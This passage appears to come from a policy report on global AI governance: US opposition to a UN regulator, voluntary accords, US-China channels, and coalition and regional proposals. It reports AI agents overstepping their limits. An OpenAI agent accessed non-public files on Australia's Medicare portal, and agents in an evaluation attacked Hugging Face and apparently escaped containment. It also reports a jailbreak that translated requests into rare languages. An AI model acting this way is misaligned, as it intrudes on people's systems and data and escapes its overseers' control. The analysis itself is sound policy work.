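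Kratsios had told the Council much the same a year earlier, when he rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI" by international bodies, as Axios (2025) reported. The Biden administration had been friendlier to the UN. It drafted the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which passed without a vote in March 2024, and its secretary of state, Antony Blinken, chaired a Council meeting on AI that December. But it never offered to put American developers under a UN regulator, so a new president might return the United States to the talks without accepting a central mandate.

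### The American arguments against a global regulator

Kratsios told the Council, "You cannot govern technology you do not understand," according to *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* in The Indian Express. He wanted the UN to share best practices so that each country could build its own expertise, and to leave the rules to national governments.

Expertise is certainly scarce. Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, warns that governments may come to depend on AI companies for the evidence they need to regulate them. He would build capacity from the bottom up, using the internet as his model. One organisation develops the internet's technical standards, regional registries coordinate its address numbers, and no single institution has authority over the whole network. Komaitis shares Kratsios's doubts about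 a global overseer, but not his confidence in light regulation. He calls mandatory testing and independent evaluation essential, and he wants experts who can challenge governments as well as companies.

The shortage is a problem for national regulators too. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas told a panel covered in Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026) that only people with access to the chips can do the research needed to hold the laboratories to account. Few governments have that access. If each government sets up its own testing institute, they will all compete for the same few specialists, which is a reason to pool the work. The UN's scientific panel exists to give every government a shared understanding of the technology, yet the United States voted against appointing the panel's members. Regulators sometimes act without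 full understanding. Drug agencies have approved many medicines because trials showed that they were effective and safe enough, before anyone could explain how they worked.

Kratsios's argument about accountability is better. He said that the American people's representatives would regulate on their behalf, and that other countries should do the same for their own people. Voters can dismiss a government whose AI policy harms them, but not the board of an international agency. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the same meeting that governments accountable to their people should shape the most important decisions about AI, though he also asked for common international standards.

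So far, however, most American AI laws have come from the states. Ellen Goodman of Rutgers Law School named New York, California, Illinois, Colorado and Utah as examples on the panel that Broadband Breakfast covered. Trump argues that the country needs no new AI-specific regulation. In Congress, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan have circulated a draft bill that would displace state laws on frontier model safety and catastrophic risk. If Congress displaced those laws without creating comparable federal duties, the accountable national regulator in Kratsios's argument would have little to enforce.

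National control also appeals to governments that voters cannot easily remove. Russia's delegate told the Council that each state should decide for itself how humans keep control of AI, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. Russia's reason is presumably sovereignty, since the argument from elections hardly applies there.

The last American argument is about competition. Kratsios said rapid progress was no reason to pause development or "to constrain it with new global governance structures", as dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* reports. Trump told the General Assembly that the United States led China "by a lot" and would stay ahead. He promised to encourage AI and "not rein it in", while the Department of Justice kept watch, according to The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN*. These remarks reflect a reasonable worry that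 a global body would become a way to slow the leader. Most members of the General Assembly have no frontier developer, so they would lose little from a pause, and a rival a few months behind could use the time to catch up, especially if it cheated.

But the United States can already prevent this by using its veto and staying out of any new treaty. Without American consent, a UN body could at most publish standards for other governments to write into their own laws, which American companies would have to follow to sell in those countries. The US government would dislike that, but other governments would be exercising the kind of national control Kratsios recommends.

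The administration also wants other countries to follow its rules. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes an executive order of July 2025 that sought worldwide adoption of American technologies, standards and governance models. Kratsios offered that year to help partners build "sovereign AI ecosystems" on American infrastructure. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (February 2026), he recalled approvingly that Vice President Vance had moved the discussion from safety to opportunity. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) summarises the speech as rejecting global governance in favour of "real AI sovereignty", which means owning and using the best technology, including components of the American "stack"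 of hardware and software. A country that accepts the offer may get better AI sooner, but it will depend more on American suppliers and gain no say over how they test their models.

### Voluntary promises at home and a coalition abroad

CSIS notes that in 2025 Kratsios dismissed existential risk, the danger that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, as an "ideological fixation". A year later he told the Council about the precautions the government had taken: working with frontier laboratories to test new models, setting up clearinghouses to coordinate the repair of security flaws, and clarifying which existing laws the authorities could use against harmful AI. Trump still ridiculed warnings that AI could "kill us all", but by then his officials were managing some of the risks.

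Six days after Kratsios spoke, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026), reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and legally unenforceable, as NDTV Profit explains in *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (September 2026). A company that advertised its compliance and then ignored the accord might still face a case under existing law for deceiving consumers.

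The administration had a stronger option than the accord, under which an auditor may find that a company has broken its promises but nobody gains the power to punish it. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Council on Foreign Relations, July 2026) suggested that the industry and the White House might soon converge on a regulator modelled on FINRA, the private body that polices American stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency. Brokers who deal with the public have to join FINRA, which examines them and can fine them or bar them from the trade. An AI version could have given national control some force without any international institution.

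Abroad, Washington works through Pax Silica, a coalition that the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure the supply of chips, critical minerals, energy and other inputs for AI. On 15 November 2026, ten of its participants met in San Francisco and signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The signatories were the United States, Britain, five Asia-Pacific countries (Australia, India, Japan, Singapore and South Korea) and three Middle Eastern ones (Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates). They describe protecting sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure as a shared endeavour, according to the text reproduced in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). The infrastructure includes ports, power systems and communications networks. Tseng's *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (2026) summarises the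 definition of a sensitive technology as one that would give "hostile actors" who obtained it a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage over the signatories.

The signatories resolved to set up working groups, and the State Department has proposed five:

- policy frameworks that favour innovation
- the adoption of AI in key sectors
- cooperation on supply chains
- "safe harbors" and hubs for supply chain security
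- the security and resilience of AI

Only the last group seems likely to discuss whether models are safe, and even there "security" may mostly mean preventing their theft. The signatories also promise to cooperate in enforcing their "respective policies", so each government keeps its own rules. Such an arrangement doesn't need a central mandate. It also fits what Kratsios told the Council, because the United States gives no outside body authority over its developers.

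China objected the next day. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, called AI a shared asset of humanity and opposed "forming exclusive groupings" along ideological lines, Tseng reports. In September China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, had attacked tech "cliques" and warned that they would leave countries with incompatible systems and technical standards. Their complaint was about acceptance rather than legality, and it has some force. The declaration does not name China, and the State Department said at the launch of Pax Silica that it did not mean to isolate any one country, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). But on the day of the signing the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop China-based companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in third countries, so Beijing had little reason to feel reassured.

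Other governments have treated Pax Silica as compatible with international oversight. Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed the declaration less than two months after their leaders joined the Norwegian and Finnish call to explore a new institution. Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that an American official expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign a week later. Three of those four had also backed the call. These governments evidently want both secure supplies from the United States and some independent check on what American companies build.

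### Why an agreement between Washington and Beijing might be enough

A related view is that the United States and China matter far more than the other 191 UN members. Frazier told the panel in September that capital, computing power and talent are in two countries, and spoke of "a bifurcated world of the U.S. and China". If both governments agreed to the same limit and imposed it on their own companies, it would cover most frontier development without a UN vote. Because both can veto Security Council resolutions, a central mandate would need their agreement anyway, and once they had agreed, the mandate might add little.

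The Cold War gives this view some support. After the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct communications link in 1963, and in 1972 they agreed on rules to stop their warships from colliding or provoking each other. Neither agreement needed UN approval. Even the Non-Proliferation Treaty began largely as a deal between the two. In August 1967 they submitted identical drafts to a disarmament conference in Geneva, and other governments then negotiated changes.

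The treaty also shows the weakness of this method, since the states that led its drafting kept their weapons and accepted far lighter inspection than everyone else. The United States and China could likewise agree to address threats to them both, such as an AI attack mistaken for an act of war, and do nothing about harms that fall mainly on other countries. A deal between them also wouldn't automatically cover a developer in a third country, or anyone who has downloaded a powerful model whose weights are public.

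The agreements between Washington and Beijing are modest. The Straits Times reported that, before Trump received President Xi at the White House on 24 September, the two governments had discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that rise to a national security level. At the meeting, Xi said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*, 2026). The next day, the United States announced an incident channel and a regular dialogue.

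The two governments described the result differently. Axios, in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026), reports that the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said both sides had agreed to use that term. The Chinese statement of 26 September calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as The Express Tribune reports in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (September 2026). The name itself hardly matters, but because the two governments described the same meeting in separate statements, they have room to disagree later about what they promised, and other states cannot hold either of them to the other's version.

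The incident channel was not yet in operation in mid-November, according to a Reuters report relayed by VOA. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, had discussed it in September, but in the meantime the two sides relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. Bessent said they would use the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen to work out how to warn each other of AI safety problems and how to share methods of testing advanced systems.

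Trump and Xi were due to meet there on 19 November. Reports of what they agreed mention "minimum guardrails" for AI and human involvement in military decisions. These phrases warrant the same caution as the September announcements. "Minimum guardrails" could mean a shared list of forbidden uses or only an intention to draw one up, and "human involvement" could mean anything from a commander who chooses each target to an officer who can switch a system off. Neither government could check the other's compliance without access to its military systems, and neither is likely to grant that access.

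A warning system requires much less trust, because each side shares only what it chooses to, and it clearly benefits both. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company by accident, a prompt message could keep Beijing from treating the intrusion as an attack. But the system helps only if each side answers the other. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the American defense secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, and Beijing declined.

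### The intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal

While the Security Council was discussing AI on 23 September, the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told reporters in New York that an OpenAI agent had infiltrated an Australian government website in June. The agent reached public and non-public files, The Indian Express reports. The site was a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the government months later, in a message to a general email address, according to 444's Hungarian account, *A nagy AI-cégek figyelmeztették a világ vezetői hatalmait* (2026).

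This case shows a gap in Kratsios's argument from accountability. Albanese can legislate for Australians, but OpenAI is an American company, and the strictest rules on how it trains, tests and contains its agents would have to come from the United States. Australians cannot vote for the people who write those rules, and they had no part in the White House Accord. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, told the Council that individual countries cannot contain such risks. One intrusion into one website is too little to prove so broad a claim, but it shows that a government can suffer an intrusion by another country's AI and not learn of it for months.

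Defenders of national control can reply that Australia can itself make companies pay for the damage their agents do, require them to report intrusions directly, and test models before they go on sale.

Liability is a real threat to a large company. Goodman told the September panel that, with no federal framework for social media, American courts had ended up doing much of the regulating, most recently through a $17 billion settlement between Meta and state attorneys general. But that took three decades, and the attorneys general were suing an American company at home. Australian prosecutors would have a harder time. Australia's computer-crime law can reach acts abroad that have results in Australia, but the basic offence requires someone who intended the access and knew they had no permission. An agent is not a legal person, and its developer may not have intended the access. A civil claim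 would depend on proving a loss, which is hard to value when an agent has only read files.

Australia could also raise the matter with the American government. International law does not usually hold a state responsible for what a private company does, but two governments can agree to settle the damage between themselves. In the 1920s, fumes from a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, were harming farms and forests across the border in Washington State. The United States complained, and in 1935 the two countries agreed to let a tribunal decide, without a mandate from any central body. The tribunal awarded damages, and in 1941 it ordered controls on the smelter and declared that no state may let its territory be used to cause serious injury by fumes in another. This is a good precedent for the American position, but the remedy took about fourteen years and depended on Canada's consent, just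 as Australia would need the consent of the United States in the Medicare case.

Direct notification would be easier to arrange. The government could name an office to receive reports, set a deadline in hours, and fine any company active in Australia that missed it. Australian law already requires operators of critical infrastructure to report the most serious cyber incidents within twelve hours. But that duty falls on the victim, who may not know of the incident, so a new rule would have to bind the developer. Without a common definition of an incident, developers would also face a different test in every country. Bengio and Altman asked the Council for shared reporting arrangements. Governments could adopt those by agreement, which would require some international coordination but no central mandate.

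Domestic evaluation is the weakest part of the reply. A government with enough computing power and specialists can identify dangerous models before they go on sale and keep them off its market, but it cannot test a model that nobody has offered for sale. According to Broadband Breakfast, the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were running inside an OpenAI evaluation, and one of the models behind them was unreleased. Australian government tests would not have caught that system before it escaped, because only OpenAI and the American authorities could inspect it.

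National measures can therefore get a country a warning and perhaps some compensation, but they can do little to prevent the next intrusion. To prevent it, foreign governments need the United States either to regulate its developers for the benefit of outsiders as well, or to let outsiders examine unreleased systems. A UN agency would need the same American consent before its inspectors could enter a laboratory in San Francisco. As an ally, Australia may have a better chance of getting that consent, and the Pax Silica working group on AI security and resilience would be a natural place to ask for a duty to notify. Kenya signed the Norwegian and Finnish call too, but it is not among the ten signatories in San Francisco and has much less to bargain with.

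## The case for coalitions that set rules without a mandate

Supporters of coalitions want willing states to agree on rules now, apply them among themselves and let others join later, because they expect an agreement among all 193 UN members to take too long. Kenya, for example, would have more bargaining power as one of thirty governments that set the same conditions for selling AI to their people. The law mostly allows such coalitions, since members consent by joining and control their own markets within the limits of their trade commitments. The coalition does not need outsiders to agree, though they may resent the result.

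The Netherlands and South Korea have led a loose effort of this kind on military AI. Their consultations produced declarations endorsing human control over critical military technologies, according to Thomas Greminger in the Asia Research Institute's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*. He calls such efforts, including those at the UN, mostly disjointed and reactive. Signing a declaration requires very little of a government, so a coalition that wants to change what developers do has to ask more of its members, such as giving up some trade.

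### The precedent of the International Energy Agency

Gabriela Ramos, a former chief of staff at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, thinks governments can build institutions quickly when they want to. In IPS Journal she writes that in past crises they "did not spend years negotiating long communiqués" but asked what a new body needed to do. Her examples are the International Energy Agency (IEA), the Financial Action Task Force on money laundering, and the OECD's framework on corporate tax avoidance.

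The IEA fits her argument best. Arab oil producers cut supplies in October 1973, and in November 1974 sixteen industrial countries signed an agreement to hold emergency stocks and share oil in a shortage. They did not ask the Security Council or the producers for permission. France stayed out because it was wary of a confrontation with the producers, and joined only in 1992.

But the founders of the IEA mostly made promises about their own oil stocks and consumption, and the largest consumer, the United States, had called the conference that led to the agency. An AI coalition might have to do without American support. Most current proposals are for middle powers, countries that are weaker than the United States and China but could matter if they acted together. They would be trying to change what American and Chinese companies do, perhaps against the wishes of both governments.

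The tax framework shows how that can go wrong. In 2021 governments agreed through the OECD on a minimum corporate tax of 15 per cent. President Trump withdrew the United States as soon as he returned to office, and Ramos writes that the effort then unravelled. In June 2025 the other G7 governments agreed to exempt American-owned groups from the main provisions, after Republicans in Congress drafted a retaliatory tax on investors from countries that applied them.

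Ramos would give an AI body an independent technical staff and two rules from the OECD's work against bribery. Under "consensus minus one", a single country cannot block an assessment that all the others approve. Under "functional equivalence", countries may use different laws if the results are comparable, so Brazil could license risky systems while Singapore tested them. She says the Basel Committee, which coordinates banking supervision, works because its officials have roughly the same powers at home. That would be hard to match for AI, because few countries have an AI ministry and, she says, none of those ministries can investigate or punish companies.

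### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, designed a coalition that would judge each country's regulation and leave the companies to national regulators. They call this jurisdictional certification. It would work in four steps:

1. Willing governments agree on minimum safety standards and found an International AI Organization (IAIO) to maintain them.
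2. Each government writes the standards into its own law. It might require a licence for models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, for the companies that train large models, and for data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips.
3. The IAIO examines whether a country has adopted the standards and can enforce them. If so, it certifies the country.
4. Certified countries refuse imports of products whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified country. They can also refuse to sell that country chips.

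Civil aviation already works similarly. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets standards and audits countries against them, but leaves penalties to governments. The US aviation regulator checks whether other countries meet the standards and can ban the airlines of those that do not. China accepts foreign crew licences only if the issuing country's requirements match ICAO's minimum.

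A country would consent to the scheme by adopting the standards. Its own regulator would then inspect its developers, and the IAIO would check the regulator. Trager and colleagues chose this arrangement because foreign inspectors with deep access to a laboratory could take its secrets home. Countries that could not afford a regulator could ask the IAIO to monitor their companies. But a government that wanted to protect a national champion would control most of the evidence about that company.

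Secrecy would also make the standards hard to write. To choose a sensible limit in FLOP, the IAIO may need to know how efficient the latest training methods are, which leading developers will not want to reveal. A government could recommend a limit without giving its reasons, but other governments might then hesitate to adopt it.

Trade penalties often fail because each government hopes that others will bear the cost. Trager and colleagues suggest making the trade bans a condition of certification. A member that kept trading with uncertified countries would then risk losing its own certificate, and with it access to other members' markets. Governments would have to coordinate to avoid enforcing the rules. But Trager and colleagues concede that if a few large markets left, others could follow until this stronger agreement collapsed.

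Uncertified countries would lose customers, and perhaps access to chips, until they brought their regulation up to standard. Trager and colleagues leave open whether the UN would be involved. They consider a UN agency, an independent non-profit organisation and a partnership between governments and private bodies, because the permanent members of the Security Council have less in common on AI than on aviation or nuclear power. All UN members would be invited to comment, but a small group could start without the others, who would then have less reason to stall.

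The scheme has two large gaps. It covers only civilian AI, so a government could train a dangerous model for its army without losing its certificate. Import bans are also harder to apply to software than to aircraft, because a customs officer cannot tell which model wrote the code in a washing machine.

A third difficulty has arisen since Trager and colleagues wrote. They assumed that the leading AI countries would begin to regulate frontier models at home, probably with licences and liability. But the United States has no federal licensing system and the White House Accord is voluntary, so the country would probably fail certification. Members would then have to bar products that contain American AI, even though many of their own businesses depend on it.

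### Conditions on a combined market

*Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (LaForge and Orr, 2026) proposes that middle powers such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's member states agree on safety requirements that AI companies must meet to access their combined markets. The requirements would include testing before deployment and independent audits. Governments would also pool money for safety research, share testing facilities and set up common systems for monitoring and reporting incidents.

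Each participating government would consent for itself, and a developer would accept the conditions by choosing to sell in the coalition's markets. Auditors and the shared facilities would verify compliance. Countries that stayed out would face no penalty, but their companies would have to meet the conditions or lose those sales. The plan does not depend on a UN vote because each government would change only the rules of its own market. LaForge and Orr want middle powers to arrive at the Geneva AI summit in June 2027 with a joint safety agenda and clear red lines for frontier development. They hope the pressure will encourage the United States and China to adopt stronger safeguards.

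This plan is simpler than jurisdictional certification and fairer to careful companies. An American developer that passed its audit could sell in the coalition's markets even if Congress never legislated, whereas the IAIO's members would shut it out along with its careless competitors. The plan is also easier to defend under trade law. Members of the World Trade Organization promise not to discriminate between similar products from different members. A testing rule that applies to every developer fits that promise better than a ban on everything from an uncertified country.

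Testing before deployment would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which involved an unreleased model. But the coalition could refuse to admit any of a developer's models to its market unless auditors had also examined how the developer contains unreleased ones. The auditors would enter the laboratory with the company's consent, so the coalition might get some of the access that no foreign government can order, although the United States could still forbid its companies to grant it.

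However, middle powers may not want joint rules. *Capability club*, a European Council on Foreign Relations article written before India's AI summit of February 2026, found that most of them were not interested in working together on regulation. Its examples were Japan, whose AI law focuses on innovation, and India, which prefers light-touch governance. Both are on LaForge and Orr's list, and neither was among the first to sign the Norwegian and Finnish call.

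ECFR would therefore have middle powers start by building AI together. The EU is investing €20 billion in "gigafactories", computing centres that would house up to 100,000 advanced chips. Other middle powers could use them in return for money and access to their own machines, and the partners would jointly research cheaper routes to frontier AI. Cooperation on rules might follow. Anton Leicht's *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* similarly advises AI safety advocates to appeal to these countries' national interests instead of arguing for global governance.

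ECFR's article appeared before the summer's incidents and the September call, and interest in rules has probably grown since. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) treats the call as a possible sign that middle powers are creating the tools and networks they need to coordinate. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, asked for coalitions of like-minded countries to build and govern the technology. Britain did not join the September statement, but its prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the General Assembly that Britain would lead work on a global agreement. Chatham House wants Britain to help drive coordination among middle powers and take a leading role on AI security. It also expects AI to be central to Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

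### A coalition led by Washington and Beijing

Scher and colleagues start with the United States and China, the two countries missing from a coalition of middle powers. Their draft treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would stop the development of superintelligence, which they define as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. They think a partial halt would fail. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused without imposing the halt on others, another developer would probably reach the frontier within a couple of years.

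The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which could later admit other members and would decide everything by consensus. A technical body would track chips, monitor training and propose changes to the limits, and either government could veto its decisions. By joining, other countries would consent to a treaty that the Council could amend without their votes. In an emergency, the technical body's director could tighten the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

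Verification would also depend on the two governments. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be present for any training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP in a member country, and both would have to approve it in writing. The Council could also order inspections of suspicious sites, up to twenty a year in each country, and the host would have 24 hours to open the site. Since the Council decides by consensus, either Washington or Beijing could block an inspection of its own territory. To partly make up for this, Scher and colleagues would protect whistleblowers, let both countries keep their own intelligence operations, and give both full access to whatever the technical body learns.

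Outsiders would fare much worse than in the other designs. Members would deny them AI chips and the equipment to make them. Under the treaty, anyone who exceeded its training limits without authorisation would also be presumed to be trying to build superintelligence. DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about three times the permitted maximum, so the presumption would apply to an outsider that repeated this work. Any member could then respond with a "Protective Action", such as sabotage, the seizure of chips or a military strike. The member would not need the Council's prior approval, but the Council would review the action afterwards.

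Leaving would be almost as hard as staying out. A member could withdraw with a year's notice, but during that year it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. It would remain exposed to Protective Actions afterwards.

The draft gives the UN one small role. Except in emergencies, a member should try other steps before taking a Protective Action, including sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. If the Council refused, the member could still act under the treaty, though the treaty could not make an attack on a country outside it lawful under the UN Charter. An appeal would be more likely to succeed than it is now, because the United States and China would both support the treaty's aims, but Britain, France and Russia could still veto it.

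Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. They outline a gradual start in which the two presidents would promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, then open secure communication channels and exchange confidential information about their most consequential systems. MIRI's *The Coalition* argues that even rivals with deep reasons for mistrust should cooperate against an AI that could destroy them both. This argument can persuade only a government that believes in the danger, and Trump was still mocking the idea in September.

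### Leverage without the leading developers

A middle-power coalition can act without the United States and China, but it would contain few of the companies it wants to restrain. According to ECFR, the two countries together released 73 cutting-edge models in 2024, compared with 13 from the rest of the world, and they host about 90 per cent of the world's supercomputing capacity. C. Raja Mohan argues in Foreign Policy's *Middle Powers Can’t Shape the Global Order* (2026) that cooperation can make middle powers less dependent on the United States and China but gives them little influence over the order those two dominate. Brookings, an American think tank, recommends a modest joint effort that preserves choice and bargaining power and avoids confrontation with either country.

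LaForge and Orr answer that developers need customers. But the threat of a ban works only if members are willing to carry it out. A government that banned an American model would first hurt its own hospitals and banks that use it, and the tax dispute suggests that Washington would retaliate.

Some middle powers have a second source of leverage because they supply the AI industry. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korean companies make most of the fast memory that AI processors need. Forethought, a research group, describes a "chips for frontier access" deal, in which American allies keep supplying chips and the United States keeps giving them its best models. It also suggests, for a much later stage, kill switches on American data centres that would let allies destroy them if the United States broke the deal. Using the switches would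 raise the same legal questions as sabotage, unless the United States had agreed to it.

But a government can use this leverage only once. If the Netherlands trades its machines for access to American models, it has less to offer in exchange for safety audits. Several of the most important suppliers have also joined the US-led Pax Silica, or may do so, and would be reluctant to use the supply chain to pressure the United States.

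MIRI argues that its proposed halt can succeed without worldwide membership, and without outside countries overtaking members, if the coalition controls advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. A coalition that includes the United States would control most of these. Middle powers on their own have some of the factories and machines but little of the cloud computing.

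Coalition members could at least make US retaliation harder by putting their rules into effect at the same time. The Paris climate agreement took effect only after 55 countries, responsible for at least 55 per cent of the world's emissions, had joined. An AI coalition could similarly delay its market rules until its members represented an agreed share of world output, so that no government faced retaliation alone.

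A coalition of a dozen large markets could probably obtain audits and incident reports from developers, because providing them costs a developer much less than losing those markets. The coalition would have little chance of stopping a training run that the American or Chinese government considers vital to its security.

### The cartel objection

Countries left outside a safety coalition may see it as a cartel, a group of sellers who restrict supply to protect their own advantage. China has made a version of this complaint about "exclusive groupings". Trager and colleagues recognise that less advanced states will be wary of being excluded from decisions about a technology that affects everyone. Their own scheme gives such states some grounds for worry, because a poor country with a few promising AI companies would have to meet a demanding foreign standard before it could export anything made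 with those companies' models. Two of the people who wrote the scheme worked at Microsoft, which could add to these states' suspicion.

Scher and colleagues' draft is much more open to the charge. It lets the two countries that lead the industry decide who else may have advanced chips and change the rules by themselves. Brazil would lose the chips if it declined to join. As a member, it could raise concerns, request inspections and recommend amendments, but the Council would decide which inspections and amendments went ahead.

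One possible defence of the plan is that the leaders would give up the most. The United States would surrender its lead in AI, and the ban on large training runs would bind American and Chinese companies like everyone else. In this respect the bargain is fairer than the nuclear one, in which five states kept their weapons. Members would also keep access to existing AI and to safe, specialised systems such as self-driving cars, though none of these terms would give members other than the leaders a vote.

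Trager and colleagues rely on open membership. Any country could join by meeting a published standard, whatever its alliances, and states without frontier developers would have seats on the IAIO's board. They also expect members to help newcomers qualify, as happens in aviation. After ICAO audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained officials there, and donors paid for courses in France, Britain and Singapore. This is a good reply if the help arrives, but without it many countries could not meet the standard.

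The charge of acting like a cartel applies least to LaForge and Orr's coalition. Its members would mostly be buyers of frontier AI with few developers to protect, and their rules would apply to sellers from anywhere. But poor countries outside the coalition could lose out if developers designed their tests around its languages and hospitals, or charged everyone for the cost of its audits. ECFR suggests that middle powers share what they build with countries in the global south, which must often choose between American and Chinese systems. Sharing would win more goodwill than promising that the rules are neutral.

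### Rival coalitions

Even a coalition that is open to new members may provoke others to build their own. The United States has Pax Silica, and China has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. If a middle-power group added a third set of tests, developers might have to satisfy all three, and governments might report incidents only to their allies. A pause within one group could also lead its rivals to speed up.

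Ian Bremmer (2026), founder of the consultancy Eurasia Group, thinks waiting is the greater risk. If middle powers do nothing, he expects the United States and China to lock developing countries into bilateral deals on infrastructure, digital systems and security, making it much harder for others to check either power. On this view, the world will divide anyway, and a third group would at least give other countries an alternative. Alex Capri, in the Asia Research Institute's *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?*, agrees that middle powers must now build safety frameworks, because the United States and China have chosen to compete. He adds that middle powers will have to work closely with Silicon Valley, which may limit how much they can demand of it.

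Scher and colleagues would avoid the problem by putting the two main rivals in the same coalition, but middle powers looked for alternatives because those rivals had not agreed. Ramos's functional equivalence is more practical for now. Two coalitions with different laws could accept each other's test results if both kept the same kinds of dangerous model off the market, so a developer could test a model once instead of twice.

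Aviation offers some encouragement for such coalitions. Fifty-two governments attended the 1944 Chicago conference that drew up the civil aviation convention. The Soviet Union refused to take part, and the others went ahead without it. ICAO became a UN agency in 1947, and the Soviet Union joined in 1970, twenty-six years after the conference. By then its airline was flying to the members' airports and had good reason to want common rules.

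## The case for regional authority and where each bloc stands

A coalition has to be assembled, but most governments already belong to a regional organisation. Several of these organisations have courts, budgets and the power to make law. Supporters of regional authority want these bodies to write the AI rules for their own territory and leave coordination to the UN. The UN Charter allows this as long as a bloc avoids "enforcement action", though it is unclear what that phrase covers.

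### Why regions might govern AI better, and what they cannot reach

The main argument for regional authority is that neighbouring states will accept stricter obligations than all 193 UN members would. The 27 members of the European Union have agreed that a large enough majority can pass a law that the rest oppose. National courts then apply that law, and the EU's own court can fine a government that ignores it. Members accepted this over decades in return for a common market, and it is hard to imagine China, India or the United States accepting the same from the UN General Assembly. Other regions have gone less far. The Economic Community of West African States has a court whose judgments bind its members, but governments have ignored many of them.

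Regional regulators may also notice problems that a distant one would miss. In 2023 researchers at Brown University translated harmful requests into Zulu, Scots Gaelic and other languages that are scarce in training data, and GPT-4 often answered requests that it refused in English. A testing institute in Johannesburg is more likely to try Zulu than one in San Francisco. Few countries in Africa or Southeast Asia could pay for such an institute alone, but ten of them could fund one together.

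However, a bloc can govern only what happens on its territory or what companies want to sell there. African Union rules on training, however strict, would not apply to a training run in Texas. Most regions have no frontier developer. They can regulate how their own people use AI and, if they have enough customers, bargain over what developers do before a sale. To bargain this way, their members have to act as one market. The eleven ASEAN countries have nearly 700 million people, but a developer banned by one of them could still sell in the other ten.

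People who argue that regional authority can govern frontier AI itself are mostly describing the European Union, which has a large market with one AI law and at least one serious developer, Mistral of France. Members of other blocs could in principle give their blocs similar powers over AI, but they have not yet done so.

The blocs also want different things. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, scored fifteen international AI instruments and institutions 0, 0.5 or 1 on how much each emphasises a given principle. Their index adds the scores for sovereignty, development and openness and subtracts those for rights and safety, so it can range from −2 to +3.

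| Grouping | Main instrument on AI | Does it bind? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act (2024) | Yes, including companies | −2.0 |
| Council of Europe | Framework Convention (2024) | Only states that ratify, once in force | −1.5 |
| ASEAN | Guide on AI Governance and Ethics (2024) | No | 0 |
| African Union | Continental AI Strategy (2024) | No | +1.5 |
| BRICS | Leaders' statement (2025) | No | +2.0 |
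| World AI Cooperation Organization | Founding agreement (2026) | Only states that ratify, once in force | +2.0 |

These scores are rough. Guey and colleagues, most of whom work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, scored the World AI Cooperation Organization based on China's proposal, before it had a founding agreement. The index also puts rights and safety on the same side, so a government that fears losing control of AI can score the same as one that mainly cares about privacy. But the gap between the EU and the African Union is wide enough to suggest that regional authority would produce conflicting rules as well as local ones.

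### The European Union

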